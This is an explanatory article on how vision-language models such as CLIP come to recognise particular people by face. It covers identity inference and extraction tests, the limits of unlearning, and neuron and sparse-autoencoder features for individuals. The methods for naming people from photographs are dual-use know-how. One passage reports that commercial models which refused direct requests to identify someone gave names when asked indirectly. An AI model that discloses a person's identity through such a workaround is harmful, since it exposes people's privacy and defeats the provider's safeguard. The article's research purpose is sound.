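# How vision-language models represent individual people, and whether those representations can be removed

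## How does a vision-language model come to link a face with a name?

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images together with text. Some of these models pick the caption that best fits a picture, some answer questions about a photograph, and some generate a picture from a written description. Their developers gather much of the training material from the web, where photographs of people often appear beside their names. If a politician's portrait appears on many pages with the same name underneath, a network that gets better at matching pictures to captions will tend to get better at matching that face to that name, even if no one set out to teach it who people are.

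The network acquires an identity representation in this way, which is whatever in its weights or activations lets it treat one person differently from others. Weights are the numbers set by training, and activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a given input. Removing a person from the model is a research problem because the model contains no table of people and faces that an engineer could edit.

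### Matching pictures with captions

Much of the research on this subject starts from CLIP, a family of matching models that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (512 of them in one common version), and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. To compare a picture x with a caption t, the model takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

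$$\mathrm{sim}(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Here f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, put the original training collection at about 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP works through them in batches. From N images and N captions it computes all N² similarities, of which only N belong to true pairs, and training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the others lower. For image i, the quantity that training reduces is

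$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(s\cdot\mathrm{sim}(x_i,t_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s\cdot\mathrm{sim}(x_i,t_j)\big)}$$

where s is a multiplier that the model learns along with its other weights. A matching term makes each caption choose among the images. Researchers call this contrastive training, because a caption only has to fit its picture better than the other captions in the batch do.

That detail probably explains much of how the model learns faces. Suppose a batch contains several portraits of men in dark suits. The suits don't help match the captions to the portraits, but the names do, so the loss falls if the image encoder registers how the faces differ and the text encoder places each name near the right one. SigLIP 2, a newer family of matching models (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., *SigLIP 2*, 2025), scores each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP makes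 the captions compete (*Person Re-ID in 2025*, 2026). A portrait with the wrong name still counts as a mismatch, so training still rewards learning names.

After training, anyone can use CLIP to put a name to a face by supplying a photograph and a list of captions such as "a photo of" followed by a name. If the captions for three names have similarities of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.22 with the photograph, the model multiplies these by s. With s at 100, the cap OpenAI set, the results are 31, 24 and 22. The model then applies a softmax, which raises e to each number and divides each result by their total. The second and third names get e⁻⁷ (about 0.0009) and e⁻⁹ (about 0.0001) times the probability of the first, which therefore gets about 99.9%. Without the multiplier, the three names would get roughly 35, 33 and 32%.

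The 99.9% is a share relative to the other names on that particular list, not the chance that the person in the photograph has that name. If the list had left out the right name, the softmax would still have divided 100% among the wrong ones, possibly giving one of them a much larger share than the rest. A user who wants the model to be able to answer "none of these" has to set a threshold on the scores.

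### Answering questions and drawing pictures

CLIP can only choose among supplied captions. Models that generate their own answers add a language model, and most have the three parts that *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes. An image encoder produces an embedding for each small patch of the picture. A projector, usually a network of one or two layers, converts these embeddings into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, or decoder, processes the converted patches together with the user's question and generates the answer. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the decoder processes the patches exactly as it would pieces of text.

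The image encoder often comes from a model trained to match images with captions. Alibaba's Qwen team, in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), started from SigLIP 2, so contrastive training on captions had already shaped the encoder before it was connected to the decoder. The team then trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens (words, fragments of words or bits of image), followed by the encoder, projector and decoder together on roughly a trillion more. Some of the data was web images whose captions another model had rewritten using the original text as a guide, so a name in the original could pass into the new caption. The team also assembled a collection about well-known things, such as landmarks, animals and food, and sampled the prominent ones more heavily.

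The decoder learns about people separately, from text, so its weights can contain a person's biography without any training on photographs. Training on images connects the face to the name and the biography, and where that connection forms depends on which weights are free to change. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the encoder and the language model stay frozen, so whatever the training adds has to fit into the projector. In Qwen3-VL, training changes every part. Qwen3-VL also sends information from three levels of the image encoder straight into the first three layers of the decoder, so a method that removed identity information only from the encoder's final output would leave these other routes open.

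Some newer models, including Qwen3.5, learn from text, images and video together from the start. The three parts have still not merged in Qwen3.5. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes a separate vision encoder that feeds the language model.

Text-to-image generators work in the opposite direction. A text encoder turns the user's description into embeddings, which guide a second network, typically a diffusion model, as it starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that many of these systems use a text encoder trained as part of CLIP. A link that a matching model learned between a name and a face can therefore end up in a generator built by someone else. The generator is also trained on captioned pictures, from which it must learn what to draw when a name appears.

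### Four abilities that come apart

When people say a model "knows" someone, they may mean that it can name a face, recall facts about a person, tell that two photographs show the same person, or draw a person on request. A model can have one of these abilities and lack another, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest.

The difference between naming a person and recalling facts about them is clearest when a model answers questions about a photograph. To say where the woman in a picture was born, a model has to identify her and then retrieve her birthplace. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) documents cases in which a model can identify the subject of a picture, and can answer the question when given the name in text, but fails when it has to do both from the picture. More often, the model fails to identify the subject.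 In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), such failures accounted for 76.3% of wrong answers on average across four models, and including the name in the question resolved 84.9% of them. The questions covered entities of all kinds, not only people, but the figures imply that about two-thirds of the wrong answers concerned facts the models held but could not retrieve from the image. This complicates removing a person from a model, because a model that no longer answers questions about someone's photograph may still answer the same questions when given the name.

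A face recognition system such as ArcFace mainly matches photographs, which requires no names. Its developers train it on faces with identity labels and no other text. The operator enrols people by storing an embedding of each face in a gallery, and the system compares a new face with the stored ones. It can recognise an obscure person from a single photograph in the gallery, but it can't name anyone who isn't there. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) describes CLIP's gallery as simply a list of names. CLIP has already learned the faces in training, though only for people who appeared in the data often enough.

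CLIP is much better at naming celebrities than at matching faces. Rubab and colleagues found that it chose the right one of 500 celebrity names for 88.7% of photographs. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), who work at the identity-verification company Persona, tested matching in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, using a threshold set to accept about one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. In one collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP's embeddings matched 16 to 20% of the pairs that showed the same person, while ArcFace's matched about 94%. In a second collection, the ranges were 4 to 14% for CLIP and 71 to 80% for ArcFace. Matching is the harder task here, since picking from 500 names tolerates errors that a threshold of one in 10,000 does not. But another reason to expect a gap is that CLIP's embedding describes the whole picture. George and colleagues found that in encoders of this type, the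 surroundings could outweigh the face when the two conflicted.

Rubab and colleagues joined the two kinds of system by fitting a single linear map from a face recognition model's embeddings to CLIP's. They fitted the map using photographs of one set of people, then applied it to others. With the best face recognition model they tried, the mapped embeddings led to the right name among 500 in 63% of cases. The names came from CLIP, since the face recognition model had never learned them.

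Researchers test question-answering models more directly. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) shows the model two faces, asks whether they belong to the same person, and records a score between 0 and 1. If there are several photographs of each person, it averages the scores over all the pairs. A model could still do well on this test after losing every name it had learned.

Rubab and colleagues fed CLIP embeddings of real photographs to two image generators and used face recognition models to measure how closely the generated faces matched the originals. Two real photographs of the same person had an average similarity score of about 0.5, and photographs of two different people scored 0.08. The generated faces scored only 0.10 to 0.17 against the originals, although hairstyle, expression and apparent age mostly survived. The researchers attributed the low scores to the generators,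 which reproduce appearance better than identity. However, the experiment started from embeddings of photographs, and a generator trained on thousands of captioned pictures of a film star may well do better when a user types the star's name.

### What it would mean to remove someone

People may object that they never agreed to the use of their photographs, or fear that strangers will use a model to identify them or make defamatory pictures of them. In the European Union, they also have a legal right to have their personal data erased, though how far this right applies to trained models is still disputed.

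The operator of a face recognition gallery can delete a person's entry. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that a trained model has no equivalent entry to delete, because no one can cleanly locate a single training example in the weights. The certain way to remove an example's influence is to drop it from the data and train a new model from scratch, which is usually too expensive for large models. Unlearning is the attempt to get a similar result more cheaply by changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data.

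Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, define the unlearning task using two sets of image-question-answer examples. The forget set holds the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds data on which the model should perform as before. The model should also keep general skills, such as reading a chart. For their experiments, they chose ten celebrities whom a small Qwen model already recognised reliably, with 500 photographs of each, and put three in the forget set and seven in the retain set.

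*SIEVE* (2026) divides the data by question rather than by person, so the same person, and even the same photograph, can appear in both the set to be forgotten and the set to be kept. For example, a model might have to stop giving a man's address but continue giving his profession. The two sets still have no example in common, since the questions differ, but the task has changed because the model may keep recognising the man as long as it withholds particular facts.

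Some methods adjust all of a model's weights. Others first locate a feature and intervene only there. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing. Researchers sometimes find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into simpler pieces.

Any removal method can aim at suppression, which stops a model from giving the information, or at erasure, which leaves nothing from which anyone could recover it. Filtering a name out of the output is suppression. So is further training that teaches the decoder to reply "I don't know" while the image encoder still distinguishes that face from all others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes this point mathematically for language models. The output can reveal very little sensitive information if the last stage of the model becomes insensitive to it, but the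 amount left in the internal activations depends on the earlier layers and stays above a lower bound regardless of the last stage.

This makes it hard to confirm erasure by asking the model questions. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tests several ways to recover information about an invented person, and acknowledges that an untried one could still reveal something.

Retraining from scratch, which the field calls the "gold standard", requires someone to decide first what counts as a person's data. A search for captions containing her name will miss photographs in which she stands unnamed in the background. Retraining also doesn't guarantee that the model will reveal nothing about her. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without any of a person's records. If a user then gives it her address and some demographic details, it may correctly guess something about her health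 from what it learned about similar people. The guess would come from other people's data rather than hers, but she might reasonably feel that this made little difference.

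## What shows that trained models recognise particular people?

A matching model always ranks some name on the list first, so a single right answer proves little. Better evidence comes from repeating the question many times and running the same procedure on people who were not in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues built the first such systematic test for CLIP. They called it an identity inference attack because an outsider could use it to find out that someone was in the training data. People can also run it on themselves. It requires a name, some photographs and access to the model's similarity scores.

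### The identity inference test

Suppose the test concerns an actress. The tester collects up to 30 photographs of her and draws up a list of 1,000 candidate names that includes her own. Hintersdorf and colleagues made up the other names by combining common American first names and surnames. The tester also needs caption templates with a blank for the name, such as "a photo of a person named ...", and the researchers wrote 21 of these. For each photograph x and each template p, the model scores all 1,000 completed captions, and the tester notes the winner:

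$$\hat z(x,p)=\arg\max_{z\in Z}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(x,\,p(z)\big)$$

Here Z is the list of names, and p(z) is the template with the name z filled in. For each template, the tester finds the name matched to the most photographs, then counts the templates for which that name is the actress's real name. If the count reaches a threshold, the tester concludes that the training data contained pictures of her with her name in the caption. For one person with 30 photographs, this requires computing 630,000 similarity scores.

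The researchers justified a threshold of only one template out of 21 by arguing that a random choice would hit the right name for one photograph in 1,000, so hitting it for most of 30 photographs by luck was practically impossible. But that argument treats the photographs as independent. If the list contains a single Japanese name, a model may pick it for every photograph of a Japanese man, even if it has never seen him. The false-positive rate therefore has to be measured.

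Their first experiment used three CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs, so the researchers could search the captions for names. They found all 507 celebrities they looked up, and ten of 18 European performers they had expected to be missing. They kept 144 people whose names occurred fewer than 300 times, and the eight whose names did not occur at all. With 30 photographs per person, the test detected more than 69% of the 144 on every model and did not wrongly flag any of the eight. On the largest model, it detected about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times.

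Eight people are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of absent people would still flag none of the eight about one time in 17.

In the second experiment, the researchers controlled who was in the training data. They started with Conceptual Captions, a collection of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor". They chose 200 celebrities who rarely or never appeared in its images and added captioned photographs of 100 of them, but not the other 100. Then they trained 18 CLIP models, using three network designs and 75, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1 photographs per added person.

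The test detected over 95% of the added people when there were 75 photographs of each, and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. With ten photographs of each person, it detected about two in three. With a single photograph, it still detected 24.9% on one of the designs. The detection rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so the first few made the most difference.

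However, the conditions favoured the single-photograph result. The model went through the training collection 50 times, so it processed that one photograph 50 times, and the collection held only 2.8 million others. The added people's names were also nearly the only personal names in the captions. Unless the candidate list included other names from the training data, a model could have favoured the right name partly because it was the only listed name it had been trained on.

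### Naming people from photographs alone

Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, ran the test on a much larger scale, using VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of about 8,000 people. The names of roughly 7,000 of them occurred more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-caption pairs. The remaining 1,000 people were treated as absent, but some of their names may have occurred up to ten times, so a few of the false positives may have been correct.

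On a CLIP model called ViT-G-14, with settings close to the original ones, the test detected 55.4% of the people in the data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Webster and Furon then used a single template and a list of about a million names from Wikipedia's pages on living people. Detection rose to 60.8%, with only ten photographs per person. At a stricter threshold, with 0.25% false positives, it rose from 16.7% to 34.6%. They attributed the gain to the variety of names. A model can sometimes pick the right name from a short list using only a person's apparent race or gender, but a long list contains many other names that fit equally well.

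In both versions of this test, the tester already knows the person's name. Webster and Furon also tried to find names the tester doesn't know, which they called identity extraction. For each photograph of a person, the model picks a name from the full list, and the tester tallies the picks. The leading name counts as an answer only if it was picked several times as often as the runner-up. Raising the required ratio yields fewer but more reliable names.

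ViT-G-14 named 32.5% of the people at a setting where 99.5% of its answers were right. This is stronger evidence than the detection rates, because the model had to choose the right name over a million others, including those of thousands of people also named in the training captions. This result needed several hundred photographs per person. With ten, the share fell to 18.7%.

Other models did much worse at 99.5% precision. ViT-H-14, trained on the same data, named only 0.65% of the people, while the much smaller ViT-B-32 named 23.2%. When Webster and Furon allowed 5% of answers to be wrong, the two models named 38.6% and 41.9%. A low score at the strictest setting may therefore reflect a few confident mistakes more than a lack of knowledge about people.

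Webster and Furon also showed question-answering models one photograph of each of 4,000 people and asked for about ten names per photograph. The right name was among the guesses for 52.5% of the people with GPT-4o, 33.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22.8% with Qwen2-72B and 8.4% with Pixtral-12B. A list of ten guesses is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which is right, so the researchers had CLIP choose among the guesses and 10,000 other names. With GPT-4o's guesses, this method correctly named 22.3% of the people at 95% precision.

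GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Pixtral declined direct requests to name someone, as the rules of some large providers require. But they gave names when asked indirectly, even though the requests contained no information about the person. The refusals therefore suppressed the models' ability to identify people without erasing it.

Webster and Furon recovered names without a list of names or a question-answering model. They repeatedly adjusted a language model so that its captions scored higher with CLIP on 50 photographs of one person. For photographs of the American politician John Kerry, the early captions described other American politicians. Across the CLIP models they tried, the right name eventually appeared for 9 to 13% of people. The language model had to know the name already, but only CLIP's scores connected it to the face.

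### Models trained on blurred faces

Blurring faces in captioned photographs before training does not always stop a model from learning to name people. *DataComp* (2023), a pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, comes with download software that detects faces and blurs them by default. Webster and Furon tested CLIP models trained on filtered parts of this pool with the blurring in place. One of them still named 16.5% of people at 99.5% precision, and 29.8% at 95%.

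To find out what these models relied on, Webster and Furon altered the test photographs, which were already loose crops around the head. They cropped one version tightly to the face, and in another they kept the surroundings but heavily blurred the face. The results below show the share of people named at 95% precision.

| CLIP model | Faces blurred in training | Original photograph | Face only | Face blurred out |
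|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | No | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14 | Yes | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16 | Yes | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.5% |

Webster and Furon report 36.3% for ViT-L-14 on the original photographs in their cropping experiment, but 24.9% at the same precision in their main comparison of models. The table uses only figures from the cropping experiment so that its columns can be compared.

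Blurring the face in the test photographs reduced the success rate to almost nothing, so hair, ears and collars were not enough for recognition on their own. Cropping the photographs to the face also eliminated nearly all of ViT-L-14's successes, which suggests that it relied on the face and its surroundings together. Cropping did not reduce ViT-B-16's success rate, but that rate was already low. Webster and Furon concluded that the blurring in training had been too weak.

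One likely reason is that the software missed many faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images from the pool. They confirmed by hand that 854 images contained human faces where the original detector had found none, which suggests 100 to 119 million such images in the whole pool. Most of these faces covered fewer than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and a model would learn little from them. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name in the picture or caption. At that rate, between six and seven million images in the pool would have both a name and an unblurred face.

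DataComp's documentation had warned that the detector could fail, that some celebrities and athletes were identifiable by their clothing, and that captions probably contained names. Blurring faces left the captions unchanged, so wherever the detector missed a face, the model could still learn to connect that face with a name.

### How much a positive result proves

People often have no direct way to check whether a company used their photographs for training. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) notes that many developers do not disclose their training data, including OpenAI for CLIP. Hintersdorf and colleagues proposed their test as a way to check, and suggested that its results could serve as evidence in court.

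How far to trust a positive result depends on how common it is to be in the data. Take the best detection rate that Webster and Furon found at 1% false positives, 60.8%, and suppose that one person in 100 was in the data. Of 10,000 people who take the test, 100 were in the data, and about 61 of them test positive. So do 99 of the 9,900 who were not. The probability that a person with a positive result was in the data is therefore

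$$\frac{0.608\times 0.01}{0.608\times 0.01+0.01\times 0.99}\approx 0.38$$

or 38%. The stricter threshold, with 34.6% detection and 0.25% false positives, raises this to about 58%. In a group like the one Webster and Furon tested, where seven people in eight were in the data, a positive result would be right more than 99% of the time. The test is thus most reliable for celebrities, whose presence in the data hardly anyone would doubt.

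Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, raise a more basic objection to using such tests as proof. They discuss membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular text or image was in the training data. To accuse a developer fairly, the accuser has to show that the model would probably have behaved differently without that item. The relevant false-positive rate is

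$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big]$$

where D₀ is the training data without the item x, f is a model trained on D₀, T is the test score, and S is the range of scores that counts as a positive. Measuring this rate would mean training many new models without x. An outsider can't do that for a commercial model, since the data and the training procedure are secret and each run is very expensive.

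Testers usually compare against items they know were absent from the training data, as Webster and Furon did with their 1,000 people. The result is an average over other people, so it does not show how often a model trained without this woman's photographs would still match her face to her name.

Publishing a work can also change the rest of the training data, because other people write about it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without any of the books would still rate "Harry Potter" as the more likely name, because of all the articles and fan pages about him. Similarly, a company might leave out every photograph from an actress's own website and still train on captioned press pictures of her. An identity test would then come out positive. The result would correctly show that the company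 had used captioned pictures of her, but it would be misleading as evidence that the company had copied her website.

Webster and Furon offer a partial defence. A face reveals little about a person's name, so a model that has never come across someone should choose almost at random among names from a similar cultural background. If the choice really were random, the false-positive rate could be calculated without training new models. Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for deliberately planted items. Suppose a publisher draws a code at random from a set of possible codes 𝒳 and hides it in an article. If the model was not trained on the article and the code influenced nothing else in the data, then

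$$\Pr[\text{the true code ranks among the top }k]\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

With 1,000 possible codes, the true one would come first by luck at most once in 1,000 times.

But names carry hints about sex, age and ethnicity. Messina, Vadicamo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval*, found signs that CLIP uses these hints. They replaced the faces in everyday photographs with those of public figures, then had CLIP search for each photograph by its caption. The right photograph came first in 12.1% of searches with the plain caption and 26.2% when the caption included the person's name. They thought the most likely explanation was that some names suggest an ethnic group and therefore certain facial features, though CLIP may also have recognised some of the faces.

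Someone who wants firmer proof therefore has to prepare before publishing their photographs, for instance by adding a random code to the captions. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as proof, as well as cases where a model reproduces a substantial piece of the training data. For a photograph that is already online without any such mark, a positive identity test is good evidence that the model connects a face with a name, but weaker evidence about which pictures it learned this from.

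### Current models and cues beyond the face

Webster and Furon tested question-answering models from 2024. The 2026 studies cover newer models and show how easily a model can seem to recognise a face when it is relying on what surrounds the face.

In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced a public figure's face with a computer-generated one in each of 132 well-known images, then asked 36 models who was in the picture. Six models named the original person at least half the time, and the highest rate was 72.7%. The name must have come from the rest of the image, so a right answer about a famous photograph is weak evidence that the model knows the face.

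The researchers also showed some of the models the original and replacement faces on their own and asked whether each was the named person. Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, told the two apart in 55 of 119 cases, and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash did so in 81. This is better evidence of face recognition, although the question supplied the name. Before building the benchmark, the researchers had also selected only people whom Kimi-K3 could identify from a portrait, without any scene to help. Current models can therefore recognise at least some public figures by face, but the benchmark can't show how many because of this selection.

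In another part of the study, Bao and colleagues inserted famous people into scenes where they could not have been, for example because they had died decades earlier. Gemini-3.8-Flash pointed out the inserted person or the contradiction in 27.5% of these images, and every other model did so in fewer than 10%. Yet the three strongest models answered at least 80% of the matching text questions correctly. The researchers inferred that the models often failed to recognise the inserted face. Some models may have recognised it without mentioning it, since the question was whether the image was authentic.

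Recognition also varies greatly between models. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5, a family of openly available models, failed to identify most celebrities. The version with 14 billion weights correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photographs of each. It named Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four and Lionel Messi in none, and twice misidentified Messi as Ronaldo. A removal experiment therefore has to check first that the model could recognise the person, because otherwise a failure to name them could be mistaken for successful removal.

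A model can name people in a photograph without recognising them. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers obscured a photograph that included Leonardo DiCaprio, then asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in it. The model named two other public figures, and gave different names when the researchers repeated the question. *Contrastive Privacy* therefore warns against treating one failed identification as proof that a picture is anonymous, since a later attempt might succeed. One correct name could also be a lucky guess, unless the model gives it repeatedly and does not give it for other faces.

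### People who are not famous

Nearly all this evidence concerns public figures. Researchers need many photographs of each person, and most avoid experimenting on private individuals for ethical reasons, as Hintersdorf and colleagues did. Some of their templates, such as "actor" followed by the name, suited only celebrities. The implications for everyone else depend largely on how recognition changes with the number of times a person appears in the training data.

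Image generators show the same tendency as the matching models. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tested several generators on 1,269 names from Wikipedia, ranging from world-famous people to obscure ones, and compared the generated images with real photographs. The more often people looked up someone's Wikipedia page, the closer the likeness tended to be, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the generator. Page views accounted for only about 13 to 28% of the variation in likeness. Even the obscure people in the test had a Wikipedia page, which most people do not.

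The training data includes private people. In a random 0.1% sample of the DataComp pool, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* found 168 résumés and cover letters that it could match to real people online, and it estimated that the whole pool contains at least 136,000. Some included a photograph. The paper also found captions that gave a person's full name with their religion or sexual orientation. But it examined only the data, so it does not show that a model trained on that data can recognise these people.

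The single-photograph experiment comes closest to testing that, but it probably overstates the risk for someone who appears once among billions of images. On LAION-400M, people who appeared 25 to 50 times were still detectable more than half the time, so a local journalist or an amateur athlete with a few dozen captioned pictures online may well be detectable too. This extrapolates from entertainers, whose pictures tend to be clear and whose captions usually give their full names.

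Studies that do address private individuals mostly supply the personal information themselves. Sun, Li and colleagues (*MultiPriv*, 2025) created fictional people with faces, names and sensitive details, and tested whether more than 50 models could connect this information. They found that 60% of widely used models could, with up to 80% accuracy. This test measures how well a model can assemble a profile from material it is given, which it can do without having learned the person's face.

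*DP^2-VL* (2026) examines a more direct route, in which someone could collect a person's private photographs and train an existing model further on them until it recognises that person and recalls facts about them. The person would not need to be famous or to appear in the original training data. The paper's test dataset covers ten people in each of seven everyday settings, with about 25 photographs per person.

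## Do single people have their own neurons or features?

A network could recognise a person in two ways. It might have one unit that responds only to a certain actress, which an engineer could switch off without affecting how the network recognises anyone else. Or it might describe every face with the same set of measurements, so that switching one off would affect everybody. Neuroscientists have found evidence for both arrangements in the brain, and researchers who study vision-language models have borrowed their ideas.

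### Neurons that respond to a celebrity

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings of single neurons in people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. One neuron fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not for 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts this result and adds that written names and names spoken by a synthesised voice could also trigger such responses. Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells because they respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. Concept cells are a minority even among selective neurons. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and only 86 of these also responded to the matching written name.

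Probably none of these neurons stands for only one person. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, but also, more weakly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

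The experiments also test only a tiny fraction of the people and things a patient can recognise. Suppose a neuron responds to one in every 100 of them. If a test includes 80, there is about a 36% chance that the neuron will respond to exactly one and look perfectly selective. If the patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, the same neuron would respond to about 100 of them.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for similar units in CLIP. A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that computes one number from its inputs, and it "fires" when that number is high. They focused on the last layer before the image encoder condenses the picture into a single embedding. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that made it fire most and generated new images that made it fire. They also drew English words as pictures and recorded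 which ones made it fire, which was possible because CLIP's image encoder had learned to read. Of 50 neurons they sampled, 76% had a clear interpretation and 18% responded to several unrelated things.

Some neurons, which the researchers called multimodal neurons, responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. OpenAI compared one of them to a human neuron that responded to photographs, sketches and the written name of the actress Halle Berry. The CLIP neuron fired for Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, but also for a picture of a spider and for the word "spider", so it responded to a theme that included the character.

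### The Donald Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues examined one person neuron in detail. It fired strongly for photographs of Donald Trump in many settings, for caricatures and effigies of him, and for political messages such as those on "Make America Great Again" hats. To measure how selective it was, they gathered about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories. Over 90% of the images that raised its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

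In a second test, they searched the web for photographs of 11 well-known people "giving a speech at a microphone" and kept those with a clear view of the face. Using the same kind of scene for everyone made it less likely that the podium or the crowd explained differences in the neuron's response. The neuron fired most for Trump and more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its output was negative for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. The researchers described the neuron as responding to a range of associated people, with Trump producing the strongest response.

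Other parts of the network can use the neuron's response to Pence. Goh and colleagues say that the Trump neuron contributes to CLIP's representation of Pence, so switching it off would probably change how the model handles pictures of Pence, as well as pictures of campaign hats. It might also fail to remove CLIP's representation of Trump. The 90% figure means that a picture which makes the neuron fire very strongly is probably related to Trump, but some pictures of him may not have this effect, and other neurons may also carry information about him. These tests record what the neuron responds to. Finding out whether the model depends on it requires an intervention, such as causal tracing.

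Goh and colleagues state that CLIP has no individual neuron for the vast majority of the people it recognises, and represents them by combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. Which people get their own neuron varied between CLIP models, partly by chance, though it seemed to depend on how often a person appeared in the training data and how strongly the public reacted to them. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They suspected that training data from 2016, instead of 2019, would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

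A model can recognise something without a dedicated neuron for it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise when one of their own photographs was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but never found one, and CLIP's representation of the city didn't seem to break down neatly into "California" and "city". They suspected that the model encoded it as a direction involving many neurons, or as some more complicated shape.

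### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

Single neurons are often a poor unit of analysis because one neuron can respond to several different things. A neuron in CLIP responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, so an engineer who disabled it to remove a man called Philip would also damage the model's representations of the two places. A common explanation is that a network represents more things than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each thing its own direction, a pattern across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover those directions.

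Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the method as they applied it to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Let x be the list of activations at one layer of the model. The autoencoder's first half, its encoder, computes the strength of each feature i:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here w_i and b_i are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features:

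$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where d_i is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activations the features fail to reproduce. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. The penalty leads the autoencoder to rebuild the activations from a few features that each fit the input closely. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and none would need to be meaningful. The original model stays frozen throughout, and the training doesn't specify which concepts to find. Researchers interpret a feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

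Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. In the largest, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Features for named people

The researchers found many features for famous people, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These features fired on descriptions of the person and on related history. The Earhart feature, for example, was active in passages about her last flight. The examples for these people were passages of text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. A person feature might therefore respond to a face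 as well, but that would need a separate test.

The bridge feature also influenced what the model wrote. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is stronger evidence than a list of passages that activate a feature, but it shows only the effect of adding a concept. Removing a concept is harder because the model may also represent it in other ways.

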